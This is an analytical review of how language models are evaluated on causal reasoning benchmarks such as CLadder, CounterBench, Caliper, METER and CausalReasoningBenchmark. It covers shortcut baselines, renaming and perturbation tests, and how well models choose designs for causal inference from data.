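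This doesn't help when all the numbers are gone, but some items can be answered without them. The collider items make up 4.4% of the test set, so a model that got them all right and guessed on everything else would score about two points above chance. The deterministic counterfactuals involve no probabilities, and if models kept their usual accuracy on those, they would add about four more. Together, these account for only about six of the 11 points. Models may have gained the rest by using background knowledge of the story's subject or patterns in the wording. Either way, they can get answers right without calculating when calculation is impossible, though they may still calculate when they can.

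### One word at a time

Removing a single token could reverse GPT-5.2's performance on a question. Clarke and colleagues gave the model each of a set of marginal questions 100 times, then gave it each version with one token removed 100 times. It answered one question correctly every time, but was wrong almost every time when they took "hard" out of "hard-working". On a nearly identical question about different variables, it was right only 8% of the time, and removing any one of many unimportant tokens raised this to nearly 100%.

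This inconsistency is a problem for anyone who needs a model to give the same answer to the same question, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned shortcuts from CLadder. If the model had been comparing the first two numbers, removing "hard" would not have changed its answer. Marginal questions are also on the bottom rung and require arithmetic rather than causal reasoning. The experiment appears to have used GPT-5.2 without its reasoning setting. In that mode, the model got 74.9% of marginal questions right, compared with 99.1% when it reasoned first. It could have answered erratically because it was guessing at a sum it hadn't worked out.

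Adding material can also lower scores. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes a system that automatically rewrites benchmark items, for example by adding a counterfactual change to the facts. On CLadder, adding such a change lowered the accuracy of the best model in each family by about 20 points, while adding irrelevant information lowered it less. Models that had learned the generator's patterns might well fail in this way, but the extra hypothetical step also makes the question harder. On school mathematics problems, *RE-IMAGINE* compared original and rewritten items with the same number of steps, and models still scored lower on the rewritten ones, so extra steps didn't explain the drop there.

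### Whether the scores fit the explanation

Clarke and colleagues conclude that models most likely score high on CLadder because they have trained on its data and learned its superficial patterns. If so, models should do best on the question types whose patterns are easiest to learn. The table shows the percentage of questions of each type that the forest and two OpenAI models answered correctly.

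| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Marginal | 93.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| Explaining away | 92.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 |
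| Natural indirect effect | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Back-door adjustment | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All items | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

The deterministic counterfactuals are the clearest problem for the explanation. The forest did no better than guessing on them, while both language models got more than 93% right when they reasoned. The forest's features could miss a pattern, or the models could have memorised the items, since there are only 960. But GPT-5.5, with the same training data, scored only 70.1% on them without reasoning.

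Across the whole test, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score from 81.4% to 94.7% and GPT-5.2's from 76.3% to 91.7%. A model that had simply absorbed a pattern should be able to use it without working anything out, so these gains are what we would expect if the models were doing the calculations. They aren't conclusive, because extra working could also help a model notice a numerical pattern and apply it correctly.

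The collider items have the easiest pattern in the benchmark, and the forest learned it perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 69.7% of them right with reasoning, slightly worse than its 73.1% without, and GPT-5.2 got 58.6% with reasoning. So neither model had learned the pattern, even if CLadder was in their training data. They also did not reliably understand colliders, since a model that did would have got these items right.

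On questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, comparing two numbers gives almost perfect scores. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 88.3% and 88.6% with reasoning, so they can't have been relying on that comparison. Because the scores are so close, the three models may be missing the same items, and the gold answers to those items may be wrong or depend on an unstated assumption. Working through the 140 or so items that each model missed could show whether this is the case.

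The forest missed about 1,300 items, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning missed about 520. Even if the forest also missed all 520 of those, GPT-5.5 would have correctly answered about 60% of the items the forest missed. The true figure is probably higher, because this calculation assumes the greatest possible overlap between their errors.

Clarke and colleagues also show that newer models do better on CLadder, with early ones slightly above chance and current reasoning models regularly above 90%. Either contamination or improvement at probability and causal inference would produce this trend. The evidence supports their warning that a high CLadder score doesn't establish causal reasoning, but it doesn't support their claim that learned shortcuts are the most likely explanation for high scores, at least for models that reason before they answer.

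### Testing the same models on CounterBench

If a model has learned to reason causally, it should also do well on a similar benchmark from a different source. Clarke and colleagues tested this with *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which introduced about a thousand counterfactual questions that use invented names and fixed rules. An item in this style might state that Blaf causes Trune and Trune causes Vork, and ask whether Vork would have occurred without Blaf. Half of the gold answers are yes and half are no.

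Every commercial model that Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%. They conclude that high performance on CLadder does not generalise.

Their other results from CounterBench point the opposite way. The four open-weight models were also at chance to begin with, but improved after training on 4,000 CLadder items:

| Model | Before CLadder training | After CLadder training |
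|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.5% | 59.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 50.4% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8% | 68.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 50.4% | 71.5% |

Whatever these models learned from CLadder carried over to CounterBench, and the largest model gained the most. The random forest did even better, scoring 79.1%. This is hard to explain because CounterBench consists of counterfactuals with fixed rules, and the forest had scored at chance on CLadder's questions of that kind. CounterBench may have its own shortcuts that resemble patterns elsewhere in CLadder.

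This is a problem for the contamination argument. If training on CLadder raises CounterBench scores, and the commercial models had learned the same patterns from CLadder, they should have scored above chance on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial models don't seem to rely on the combination of features that the forest and the trained models use. If so, the experiments with the forest and the trained models do little to explain how the commercial models got their CLadder scores.

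It is also doubtful that the commercial models perform at chance. GPT-4o scored 52.8% when Chen and colleagues asked it directly, but 75.8% with CausalCoT, a prompt that leads the model through steps such as writing down the graph and stating the question formally. It scored 89.4% with their own method, CoIn, which has the model work step by step and lets it go back to correct itself. Two doctoral students averaged 97.75%. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on CounterBench, which scored between 76.7% and 85.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%, about 33 points more than in Clarke and colleagues' test.

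The prompt is a likely cause of the difference. Clarke and colleagues asked the commercial models for a one-word answer, which prevents a model without a reasoning setting from working through the problem. Such a model may then give the same answer every time, which scores 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of yes and no answers. Chen and colleagues found that some of the models they tested did this.

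An unstated assumption in the questions might explain why GPT-5.5 was at chance even with reasoning, which the one-word prompt does not. "Blaf causes Trune" implies that Trune would not have occurred without Blaf only if nothing else could have caused Trune. A cautious model might not assume this, and keep choosing "yes" because Trune could still have occurred. This can't be an obstacle in every set-up, since GPT-4o and the doctoral students did well on such questions, but a structured prompt may help a model settle on the intended reading. Without a count of each model's yes and no answers, we can't tell whether the chance-level scores come from a bias towards one answer, so they are poor evidence that models can't do the reasoning.

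Good performance on CounterBench may not generalise far either. Wang and colleagues compared the same six models on 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on CounterBench and fourth on the open questions, while Claude Opus 4.7 came fourth on CounterBench and second on the open questions. The correlation between the two rankings is only 0.2, although six models are too few to measure it well. The open questions also test general knowledge and the quality of a written explanation, so there is no reason to expect the rankings to match closely.

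### Why an earlier search found little

Two years before this dispute, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, looked for shortcuts in 19 benchmarks, including CLadder. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The team trained simple classifiers to predict the gold answers, mostly from the words and pairs of adjacent words in each item.

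They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When half of the answers are yes and half are no, a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60% accuracy. The classifiers exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. Kappa was consistently above 0.6 on a set of legal questions about corporate lobbying and a set of questions about spatial relations. According to Clarke and colleagues, the study found CLadder to be among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts. Their own forest's accuracy of 86.8% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.74 if CLadder's answers were evenly split.

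The two results are compatible because the classifiers used different features. Suppose 40% of untreated people and 60% of treated people recover in one item, and the figures are reversed in another. The two items contain exactly the same words but have opposite answers. A classifier that counts words and adds up a weight for each must give both items the same answer, but the forest can distinguish them because one of its features is whether the first number is larger than the second.

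A search that finds no shortcuts therefore rules out only the kinds it could have found. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this, and describe single words and word pairs as a narrow set of cues. Likewise, the forest's failure on deterministic counterfactuals doesn't prove that those items are free of shortcuts.

To find out whether language models were using the cues, they also divided each benchmark's items into those the classifier had predicted correctly and those it had not, and compared the models' scores on the two groups. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the predictable items. The evidence was only moderate, and the predictable items may have been easier. Still, the comparison tests the models as well as the benchmark, and it would be easy to repeat on CLadder with the forest. If GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored nearly 100% on the items the forest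 got right and not much more than 60% on the ones it got wrong, the case that the model uses shortcuts would be much stronger.

### Three remedies

Clarke and colleagues suggest three ways to make generated benchmarks more trustworthy. The most ambitious is to build a generator so faithful to its subject that any pattern in its items would also hold in the real world, so a model that learned the patterns would have learned something useful. They think this is unlikely unless the data come from real systems.

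An imperfect generator could still be much better than CLadder. Several of the flaws that Clarke and colleagues describe look fixable, though they doubt that the fixes would be easy. A generator could include confounded cases in which the raw comparison points the wrong way, as in the hospital example, and could pair collider items with similar items in which the effect is real. These repairs would remove only the patterns that someone has found, and the forest's 81% on natural direct and indirect effects suggests that there are others nobody has explained.

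Another remedy is to keep the generator and its items secret, as the organisers of some causal inference competitions have done, so that models can't learn patterns from the items. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Clarke and colleagues discovered from CLadder's public code that the collider answers depend only on wording. Giving an independent reviewer access to the code would reduce this problem. The items may also not stay secret for long, since testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it.

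The easiest remedy is to train a simple model on the public data and report its score beside the language models' scores. This takes an afternoon with a labelled dataset. A score of 94.7% is less impressive beside a forest's 86.8% than beside the 50% expected by chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the forest trained on almost 9,000 items with answers, while the language models' prompts included no answered items. A language model could also score below the forest and still be reasoning, as the results on the effect of treatment on the treated suggest.

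The baseline is therefore most useful when researchers report it separately for each question type. The forest scores 97% on CLadder's average treatment effects, so a language model's 99% there is very weak evidence of causal reasoning. A score of 94% on deterministic counterfactuals is worth investigating, because the forest does no better than chance on them.

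## Changing the question to see whether the answer follows

Researchers can change part of a question and ask it again to find out what a model's answer depends on. If the model reasons causally, its answer should stay the same when only the names or wording change (invariance) and should change when a change in the causal structure changes the correct answer (sensitivity).

The table shows a short story in three versions.

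| Version | Story | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rain flooded the road, and the flood delayed the bus. | Did the rain delay the bus? | Yes |
| New names | Drolm flooded the pask, and the flood delayed the vint. | Did the drolm delay the vint? | Yes |
| New structure | Rain fell. A burst pipe flooded the road, and the flood delayed the bus. | Did the rain delay the bus? | No |

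Testing invariance alone is not enough. A model that says "yes" whenever a question asks about two things from the same story would get both the original and the renamed version right while ignoring the causal structure. This failure shows up only in the burst-pipe version, where the correct answer changes. Testing sensitivity alone is not enough either, because a model that switched its answer after any edit would get the burst-pipe version right but would also switch when only the names changed.

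CLadder has the same problem. A model can solve most of its treatment-effect items by comparing the first two numbers, and because that rule doesn't depend on names, a model using it would pass any renaming test.

Researchers also test outside causal reasoning whether a model keeps its answer when only the wording changes and revises it when a relevant fact changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) rewords problems and uses a language model to check that the new text still implies the original. *VisualFLIP* (2026) edits the detail in a picture that determines the answer, such as the number of tiger faces, so a model that repeats its old answer can't have used that detail. These tests work only if the edit changes what it is supposed to change and nothing else, and several of the causal studies don't meet this condition.

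### Replacing familiar names

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tests whether models' answers stay the same when variable names are replaced with X₁, X₂ and so on. "Smoking" might become X₁ and "cancer" X₂, while the numbers and causal wording stay the same. The paper applies this change to CLadder, e-CARE and CRASS (274 multiple-choice questions about what would have happened under other conditions). The table shows average accuracy for five small models (up to 14 billion parameters) and nine large ones (at least 70 billion). The small models' averages for CRASS and e-CARE exclude Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer every time.

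| Benchmark | Small, original | Small, renamed | Large, original | Large, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, intervention questions | 61.8% | 54.2% | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| CRASS | 74.8% | 47.8% | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 68.3% | 57.2% | 81.1% | 63.0% |

Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning without familiar words. They reject the explanation that renaming just makes the text harder to read, because the small models' scores did not fall on CLadder's association questions or on the version of CLadder that already uses nonsense words. But those scores had little room to fall, because they were already close to what guessing would achieve. The small models got only 50.8% of the association questions right before the renaming, and on the nonsense version Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every intervention question.

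The renaming also damaged some items. One original question gives figures for people who drink coffee and asks whether drinking coffee makes a ringing alarm more likely. The renamed version still gives figures for people who "drink coffee" but asks, "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?" In another item, "freckles" becomes X₃ in the premises and X₂ in the question, although X₂ already stands for "treatment", so the new question is about a different variable and the old gold answer may be wrong. Yu and Zhou printed these examples because the model's confidence fell furthest on them, so they may be unusually bad. They acknowledge that some phrases became ungrammatical but argue that this can't explain the overall pattern.

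The problem is worse for CRASS and e-CARE, which have no list of variables, so the program replaced every noun. In e-CARE's question about Tom holding a copper block over a fire, that would remove "copper", "block" and "fire", leaving no way to tell that the object conducts heat. Even a person who reasoned perfectly would do badly, so the large falls on these two benchmarks are poor evidence about causal reasoning. *Vernier* (2026), a follow-up study, uses Caliper's renaming for the same three benchmarks.

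Minor spelling changes can lower scores even on tasks that have little to do with causes. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 88% to 77% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. So a drop in a model's score after renaming may partly reflect a general difficulty with unusual text.

The Caliper results also come from models that had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. These losses are all smaller than the large models' averages, though about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's outputs contained no usable answer. Worked examples also helped one of the small models, Qwen2.5-14B. With five examples, it answered 72.2% of the renamed CLadder questions correctly, more than it did on the originals without examples.

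### When invented words seem to help

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *CausalityCheck*, got what looks like the opposite result. They started with 1,200 questions from the hard version of CausalProbe-2024, the benchmark based on news articles, and used GPT-5 to turn each question into four tasks:

- Answer the original question.
- Judge whether the passage gives enough information to answer it.
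- Judge whether a proposed chain of causes is correct.
- Grade a conclusion as correct and reliable, correct but prone to error, incorrect but close to correct, or incorrect and unreliable.

Each task comes in four versions: the original, one with a reworded passage, one with an irrelevant detail added, and one with a key name replaced by an invented one, such as "synthetica cognita" for "artificial intelligence". The team sampled a quarter of the results and had graduate students check them, which left 8,920 items. Of the 18 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 71.4% overall, and Mixtral 8x7B lowest, at 51.2%.

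Every model but one did better on average with invented names than with the original wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 69.7% to 80.9%, and GPT-5.1 from 70.8% to 74.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that familiar names lead models to answer from memory, whereas invented names make them rely on the passage. But the results for individual tasks are less consistent. The table gives accuracy with the original name, then with the invented one, for the seven general-purpose models.

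| Model | Enough information? | Correct chain? | Grade the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 → 78.7 | 48.1 → 93.1 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.2 → 83.9 | 60.1 → 54.4 | 36.1 → 60.3 |
| Grok 4 | 78.4 → 70.7 | 72.9 → 77.6 | 29.3 → 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.1 → 87.1 | 48.3 → 52.1 | 42.3 → 48.5 |
| GPT-5 | 90.9 → 82.9 | 48.4 → 48.1 | 29.9 → 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 → 76.4 | 49.6 → 49.0 | 29.1 → 48.4 |
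| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.4 → 74.2 | 51.5 → 50.3 | 34.6 → 46.2 |

Six of the seven models did worse with an invented name when judging whether there was enough information. Most of the overall gain comes from grading conclusions, where the line between "correct but prone to error" and "incorrect but close to correct" is hard to draw and human annotators agreed least. The checks also removed different items from each version, so the two figures in a cell don't come from exactly the same questions. CausalityCheck therefore doesn't show that invented words generally improve causal reasoning, nor does Caliper show that they destroy it.

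Claude's jump from 48% to 93% on causal chains is odd, but it recurred when Li and colleagues repeated the test three times. They think Claude may avoid negative conclusions about certain subjects. Their evidence is a chain about critical press coverage of AI, which Claude misjudged but got right when the passage called AI something else. A single item is weak evidence for such a broad explanation.

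They also interpret low scores on causal chains as a sign that models reach correct answers by the wrong route. Most of the larger models got over 98% of the original questions right but only about half of the chains. But a model would also get half the chains right by giving every one the same verdict, so these scores may reflect confusion about the task. Only 29% of the sampled original questions passed inspection, partly because answer options were open to dispute. The questions that remained were probably the clearest, which would help explain the near-perfect scores. Disputed options may also have lowered scores on CausalProbe itself.

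Accuracy was 49% without worked examples in the prompt and 71% with them, a difference about as large as the one between the best and worst of the 18 models.

### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains pairs of questions that mention the same events but have opposite answers. In one pair, the answer is no when the question is whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and yes when it is whether the monsoon will increase both. Other pairs reverse the answers, so the form of a question doesn't reveal its answer. For example, typing practice increases typing speed during city budget week, but city budget week increases neither practice nor speed.

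The benchmark has separate sets for confounders, chains and colliders. One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test, so a model that learned to associate umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon with "no" would get the test question wrong.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, in three ways. The first used only questions and answers, and the second added written reasoning. The third began the same way as the second but gradually stopped training the model to reproduce the reasoning, starting from the beginning of the text, in the hope that the model would learn to reason internally. Each test had 1,000 questions.

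| Training | Confounders | Chains | Colliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning gradually removed | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang and colleagues take the poor results of answer-only training as a sign that the model was matching similar questions. But a model that did this consistently would have scored close to zero, because the matching question always has the opposite answer. Its scores hardly moved, so it seems to have learned very little from the answers, rather than to have learned to match questions. The scores of IBM's PowerMoE-3B, another small model, also barely changed after answer-only training.

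Written reasoning clearly helped, but perhaps by giving the model the facts it needed. The questions don't include a causal graph, so answering them requires knowledge of how the events are related. The reasoning for the first monsoon question includes the facts that no causal path runs from umbrella sales to traffic jams and that the monsoon lies on a back-door path between them. A model that has learned these facts can answer the other question in the pair. It would still be using the causal structure, not just matching words, to give the two questions different answers. A test on events absent from the training data would show whether the model had learned to work out the structure itself.

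The team then added an irrelevant passage before the reasoning in the training texts. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the model trained on written reasoning and by 9 points for the model trained while that reasoning was gradually removed. Wang and colleagues conclude that internal reasoning depends less on superficial wording. The smaller drop may have a simpler explanation, because their method removes the beginning of the text first, which is where they put the irrelevant passage.

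### Stories told backwards and stories that defy expectations

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested both demands with stories about chains of events. To test invariance, they told some stories backwards. One begins with a charity fundraiser, then goes back to the wine tasting that made it possible, and then to the art exhibition that led to the tasting. Reversing the order doesn't change what caused what, but GPT-4o did much worse on backward stories, especially long ones. It often identified the event mentioned first as the cause.

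One test of sensitivity used stories that contradict what a model would predict. In one story, a stressful job makes a woman sleep less, the lack of sleep makes her happier, and her happiness sharpens her thinking. A model asked whether the job made her happier should answer yes.

They compared having the model answer such questions directly, reason step by step first, and just list the events in causal order so that a program could work out the answers from the list. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on chains from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims taken from the web. GPT-4o wrote some of the stories, and the others consist of sentences from web pages.

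| Stories | Direct answer | Step by step | Graph only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o, as expected | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by GPT-4o, unexpected | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, as expected | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, unexpected | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

GPT-4o could evidently recover the chain from an unexpected story, yet its answers often conflicted with that chain. In a related experiment with backward stories, the researchers gave the model both its own graph and the story, and the graph's advantage disappeared. They suspect that seeing the story again makes the model return to its shortcut.

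Part of the advantage may come from the instructions, though. The prompt for extracting a graph states that all the events form a single chain. In a chain, every event directly or indirectly causes all the later ones, so the model only has to put them in order. The direct question doesn't include this information, so the model has to decide whether the two events are connected at all. When the stories had branching graphs, extracting the graph brought no significant improvement. We would expect this if the hint about the chain mattered, but the models also already had less trouble with branching stories.

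Some of the direct questions are also debatable. One web story says that fatigue among miners and factory workers can cause accidents, and then that "these accidents" are the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. The second sentence clearly came from a text about different accidents, so a careful reader could deny that the miners' fatigue causes those injuries. Human reviewers recovered the intended chain at least 97% of the time, but they too were reconstructing chains, so their success doesn't show the yes-or-no questions were fair.

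### Three questions about one passage

Scores on different rungs of Pearl's ladder are hard to compare if the questions are about different passages, since some passages may be harder to understand. *METER* avoids this by using the same 4,145 passages for all three rungs, with three five-option questions about each passage. The questions cover what caused an event, what a new action would do, and what would have happened if something had been different.

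The team also tried to prevent models from answering from memory. They gave three language models each pair of events without the passage and kept the pair only if all three answered that there was no causal link. The table shows accuracy without worked examples, along with the human scores.

| | Finding causes | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
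| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as good as people at finding causes, but its score was 20 points lower on counterfactuals, while the human score was only five points lower. Poorly written counterfactual questions would have lowered the human score too, so they can't explain most of the gap. But the top two rungs also require inferring the result of an imagined change, whereas the passage often states the cause of an event explicitly ("causing", "because"). The decline is therefore good evidence that models are worse at such inferences, but not that they fail specifically at Pearl's higher rungs.

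Each question has four wrong options of known types, so the team could see what kinds of mistakes the models made. The paper reports these errors as shares, which the table converts into approximate counts for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Type of wrong answer | Finding causes | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant | 193 | 204 | 230 |
| Without support in the passage | 122 | 438 | 705 |
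| Contradicts the passage or question | 51 | 172 | 367 |
| Reverses cause and effect | 57 | 139 | 93 |

An irrelevant answer to why a car crashed might be that it was on Main Street. An unsupported answer to the question about reopening a blocked artery might be that the procedure halves the risk of death, when the passage gives no such figure. *METER* attributes errors in finding causes mainly to distraction by irrelevant facts, and errors on the other two tasks to unfaithfulness to the passage. However, distraction seems to have been about equally common on all three tasks, with unfaithfulness causing additional errors on the other two.

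To find out why, the team measured how strongly different parts of the text influenced the choices of the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The relevant sentences had less influence on intervention and counterfactual questions. When the team marked those sentences in the prompt, accuracy rose by 3 points for finding causes, 2.5 for interventions and 4.6 for counterfactuals. So overlooking the evidence causes some errors, but if it caused most of them, marking the evidence should have raised accuracy far more.

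### Whether newer models behave the same way

The newest models in these five studies date from late 2025, and CausalFlip used only models with about 3 billion parameters. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, with a disturbance that confuses correlation with causation. But it used long scientific conversations, so it doesn't repeat any of the experiments described here.

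GPT-5.5's result on the easy and hard versions of CLadder is the closest thing to a repeat, and it goes against Caliper's conclusion. The hard version tests sensitivity because it reverses the effects in familiar stories, and GPT-5.5 did equally well on both versions when it reasoned first. But GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, is still fragile to odd spelling. It lost even more accuracy to typos with its reasoning mode on, an average of 14.7 points, so reasoning doesn't protect against every change in wording.

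Built-in reasoning seems to reduce the causal weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than the other large models when Caliper replaced the names. GPT-5 with high reasoning did about as well on backward stories as on forward ones, and Yamin and colleagues found that it also did much better on unexpected stories. Findings about models without built-in reasoning, such as Caliper's main result and GPT-4o's trouble with stories, are therefore the least likely to hold for current systems. The decline that *METER* found is more likely to persist, because it was still about 20 points in Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both of which reason before answering.

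## Drawing causal conclusions from data

To answer a causal question from data, an analyst must first choose a design. A design is a way of comparing cases, together with the assumptions under which the comparison reveals the treatment's effect. Choosing the design and the right control variables is called identification. The analyst then calculates the effect, which is called estimation.

With the hospital's thousand patients, an analyst who stops at the raw comparison could get only the second part right. In that comparison, recovery is 12 percentage points lower with treatment. The usual formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 18 points lower. The arithmetic is correct, but after adjustment for severity, recovery is 15 points higher with treatment, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

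The analyst cannot tell from the first result alone that it is wrong. Its standard error is slightly smaller than that of the right answer, but a standard error measures only how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. With ten times as many patients, the interval would narrow to between 10 and 14 points lower, and the hospital would be more confident that a helpful treatment was harmful.

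This analysis would pass a benchmark that checks only whether the code runs and fail one that checks only the final number, but the failure would not show whether the design or the calculation was wrong.

### Known traps

In CausalPitfalls, Du and colleagues test whether models notice such problems. The benchmark has 15 challenges in six categories: confounding and selection, interventions, counterfactuals, mediation, the discovery of causal structure, and whether a result carries over to other populations. Each challenge has five questions, which give progressively fewer hints, and five simulated datasets of more than 500 rows each.

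GPT-4o grades the answers using a list of points for each challenge. For Simpson's paradox, a model gets full marks only if it recognises the confounder, describes the effect within each subgroup and explains that the overall figures are misleading. Du and colleagues call the average share of points across all the challenges "causal reliability".

Three doctoral students in statistics regraded 150 of the answers, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the available points. GPT-4o's grades are accurate enough for comparing averages if the errors go in both directions, but 11% is a large error for a single answer when most models earned less than a third of the points.

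The ten models answered in two ways. In direct prompting they read the data in the prompt, and in code-assisted prompting they wrote a program and interpreted its output. Six of them scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Direct, all questions | Code, all questions | Direct, hardest questions | Code, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 17.8 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 7.7 | 19.7 |
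| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 36.1 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 21.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

Hardly anyone could compare subgroups by reading 500 rows, so the scores without code partly measure mental arithmetic. Models that can write working code avoid this problem. The weakest models scored lower with code because their programs often failed, but one chance to fix the errors brought their scores back up to the level they reached without code.

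Code raised o4-mini's score on confounding from 41 to 62, but lowered its score on mediation from 58 to 50 and on causal structure from 37 to 27. This is roughly what we would expect if code helps with estimation but the model still has to choose what to estimate.

The effect of the hints also supports this. With direct prompting, o4-mini earned 61% of the points on the easiest questions, which name the confounder, and 18% on the hardest. The grading may explain some of that drop. The easiest question on Simpson's paradox lists what the answer should contain, including confidence intervals, but the hardest doesn't, so a model that adjusted for age and gave the right answer could lose points for not explaining the paradox.

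Du and colleagues also tested whether a drink's name affects the conclusions models draw from data. They simulated data in which the drink was either good or bad for health, and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that HealthPlus was beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the drink was beneficial regardless of its name or the data. Each model was therefore right in two of the four combinations of name and health effect. The test used a single scenario and models from 2024 and early 2025, so it shows that models can disregard data but not how common this is now.

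### Naming a design and specifying it

Adjustment works only if someone has measured the confounders. When nobody has, researchers look for a design that gets around them. Three are especially common:

- **Difference-in-differences** compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. It assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the treatment.
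- **Regression discontinuity** compares cases just on either side of a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won an election and candidates who narrowly lost.
- **Instrumental variables** use something that changes who gets the treatment, has no causes in common with the outcome and affects the outcome only through the treatment.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores the research design and the estimate separately. The first version has 173 questions on 138 real datasets, taken from political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, the model must fill in a specification of the design, treatment, outcome, controls and causal quantity, and write a program that estimates the effect and its standard error.

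One question is whether voting in a November 2007 local election made people more likely to vote in a primary the following January. Comparing voters with non-voters would be misleading, because people who care about politics vote in both. But before the November election, researchers sent letters to randomly chosen households, and the letters can serve as an instrument.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the letters raised turnout by 5 points in November and by 1 point in January. If they affected the January vote only by getting people to vote in November, then every five extra November voters produced one extra January voter, and the effect of voting in November on voting in January is 1/5, or 20 points. This is the effect on people who voted because of a letter, and it may not hold for people who always vote or never do. Economists call it a local average treatment effect, and a specification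 that described it as the average effect on everyone would be wrong. A model that took the letter as the treatment would answer 1 point, which is the effect of the letter on January turnout, not the effect of voting in November.

GPT-5, with reasoning, got these shares of the specifications right:

| Part of the specification | Correct |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 95.4% |
| Details specific to the design, such as the instrument | 87.9% |
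| Design | 84.4% |
| Treatment | 80.3% |
| Controls | 69.9% |
| Causal quantity | 61.3% |
| Everything | 30.1% |

GPT-5's most common mistake was getting the causal quantity (whose average effect the analysis measures) wrong, which it did in 67 of the 121 flawed specifications. It got the controls wrong in 52, leaving out a necessary control in 36 and including a variable that the treatment might have changed in 17.

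The 30% is much lower than the 84% because an error in any of the six parts makes the whole specification wrong. If errors in the six parts were independent, the accuracy rates for the individual parts would leave only 24% of specifications fully correct. Fully correct specifications were most common for regression discontinuity (39%) and least common for difference-in-differences (25%). In the current version, which has 174 questions, the tested model names the right design in 81% of cases and gets the whole specification right in 38%.

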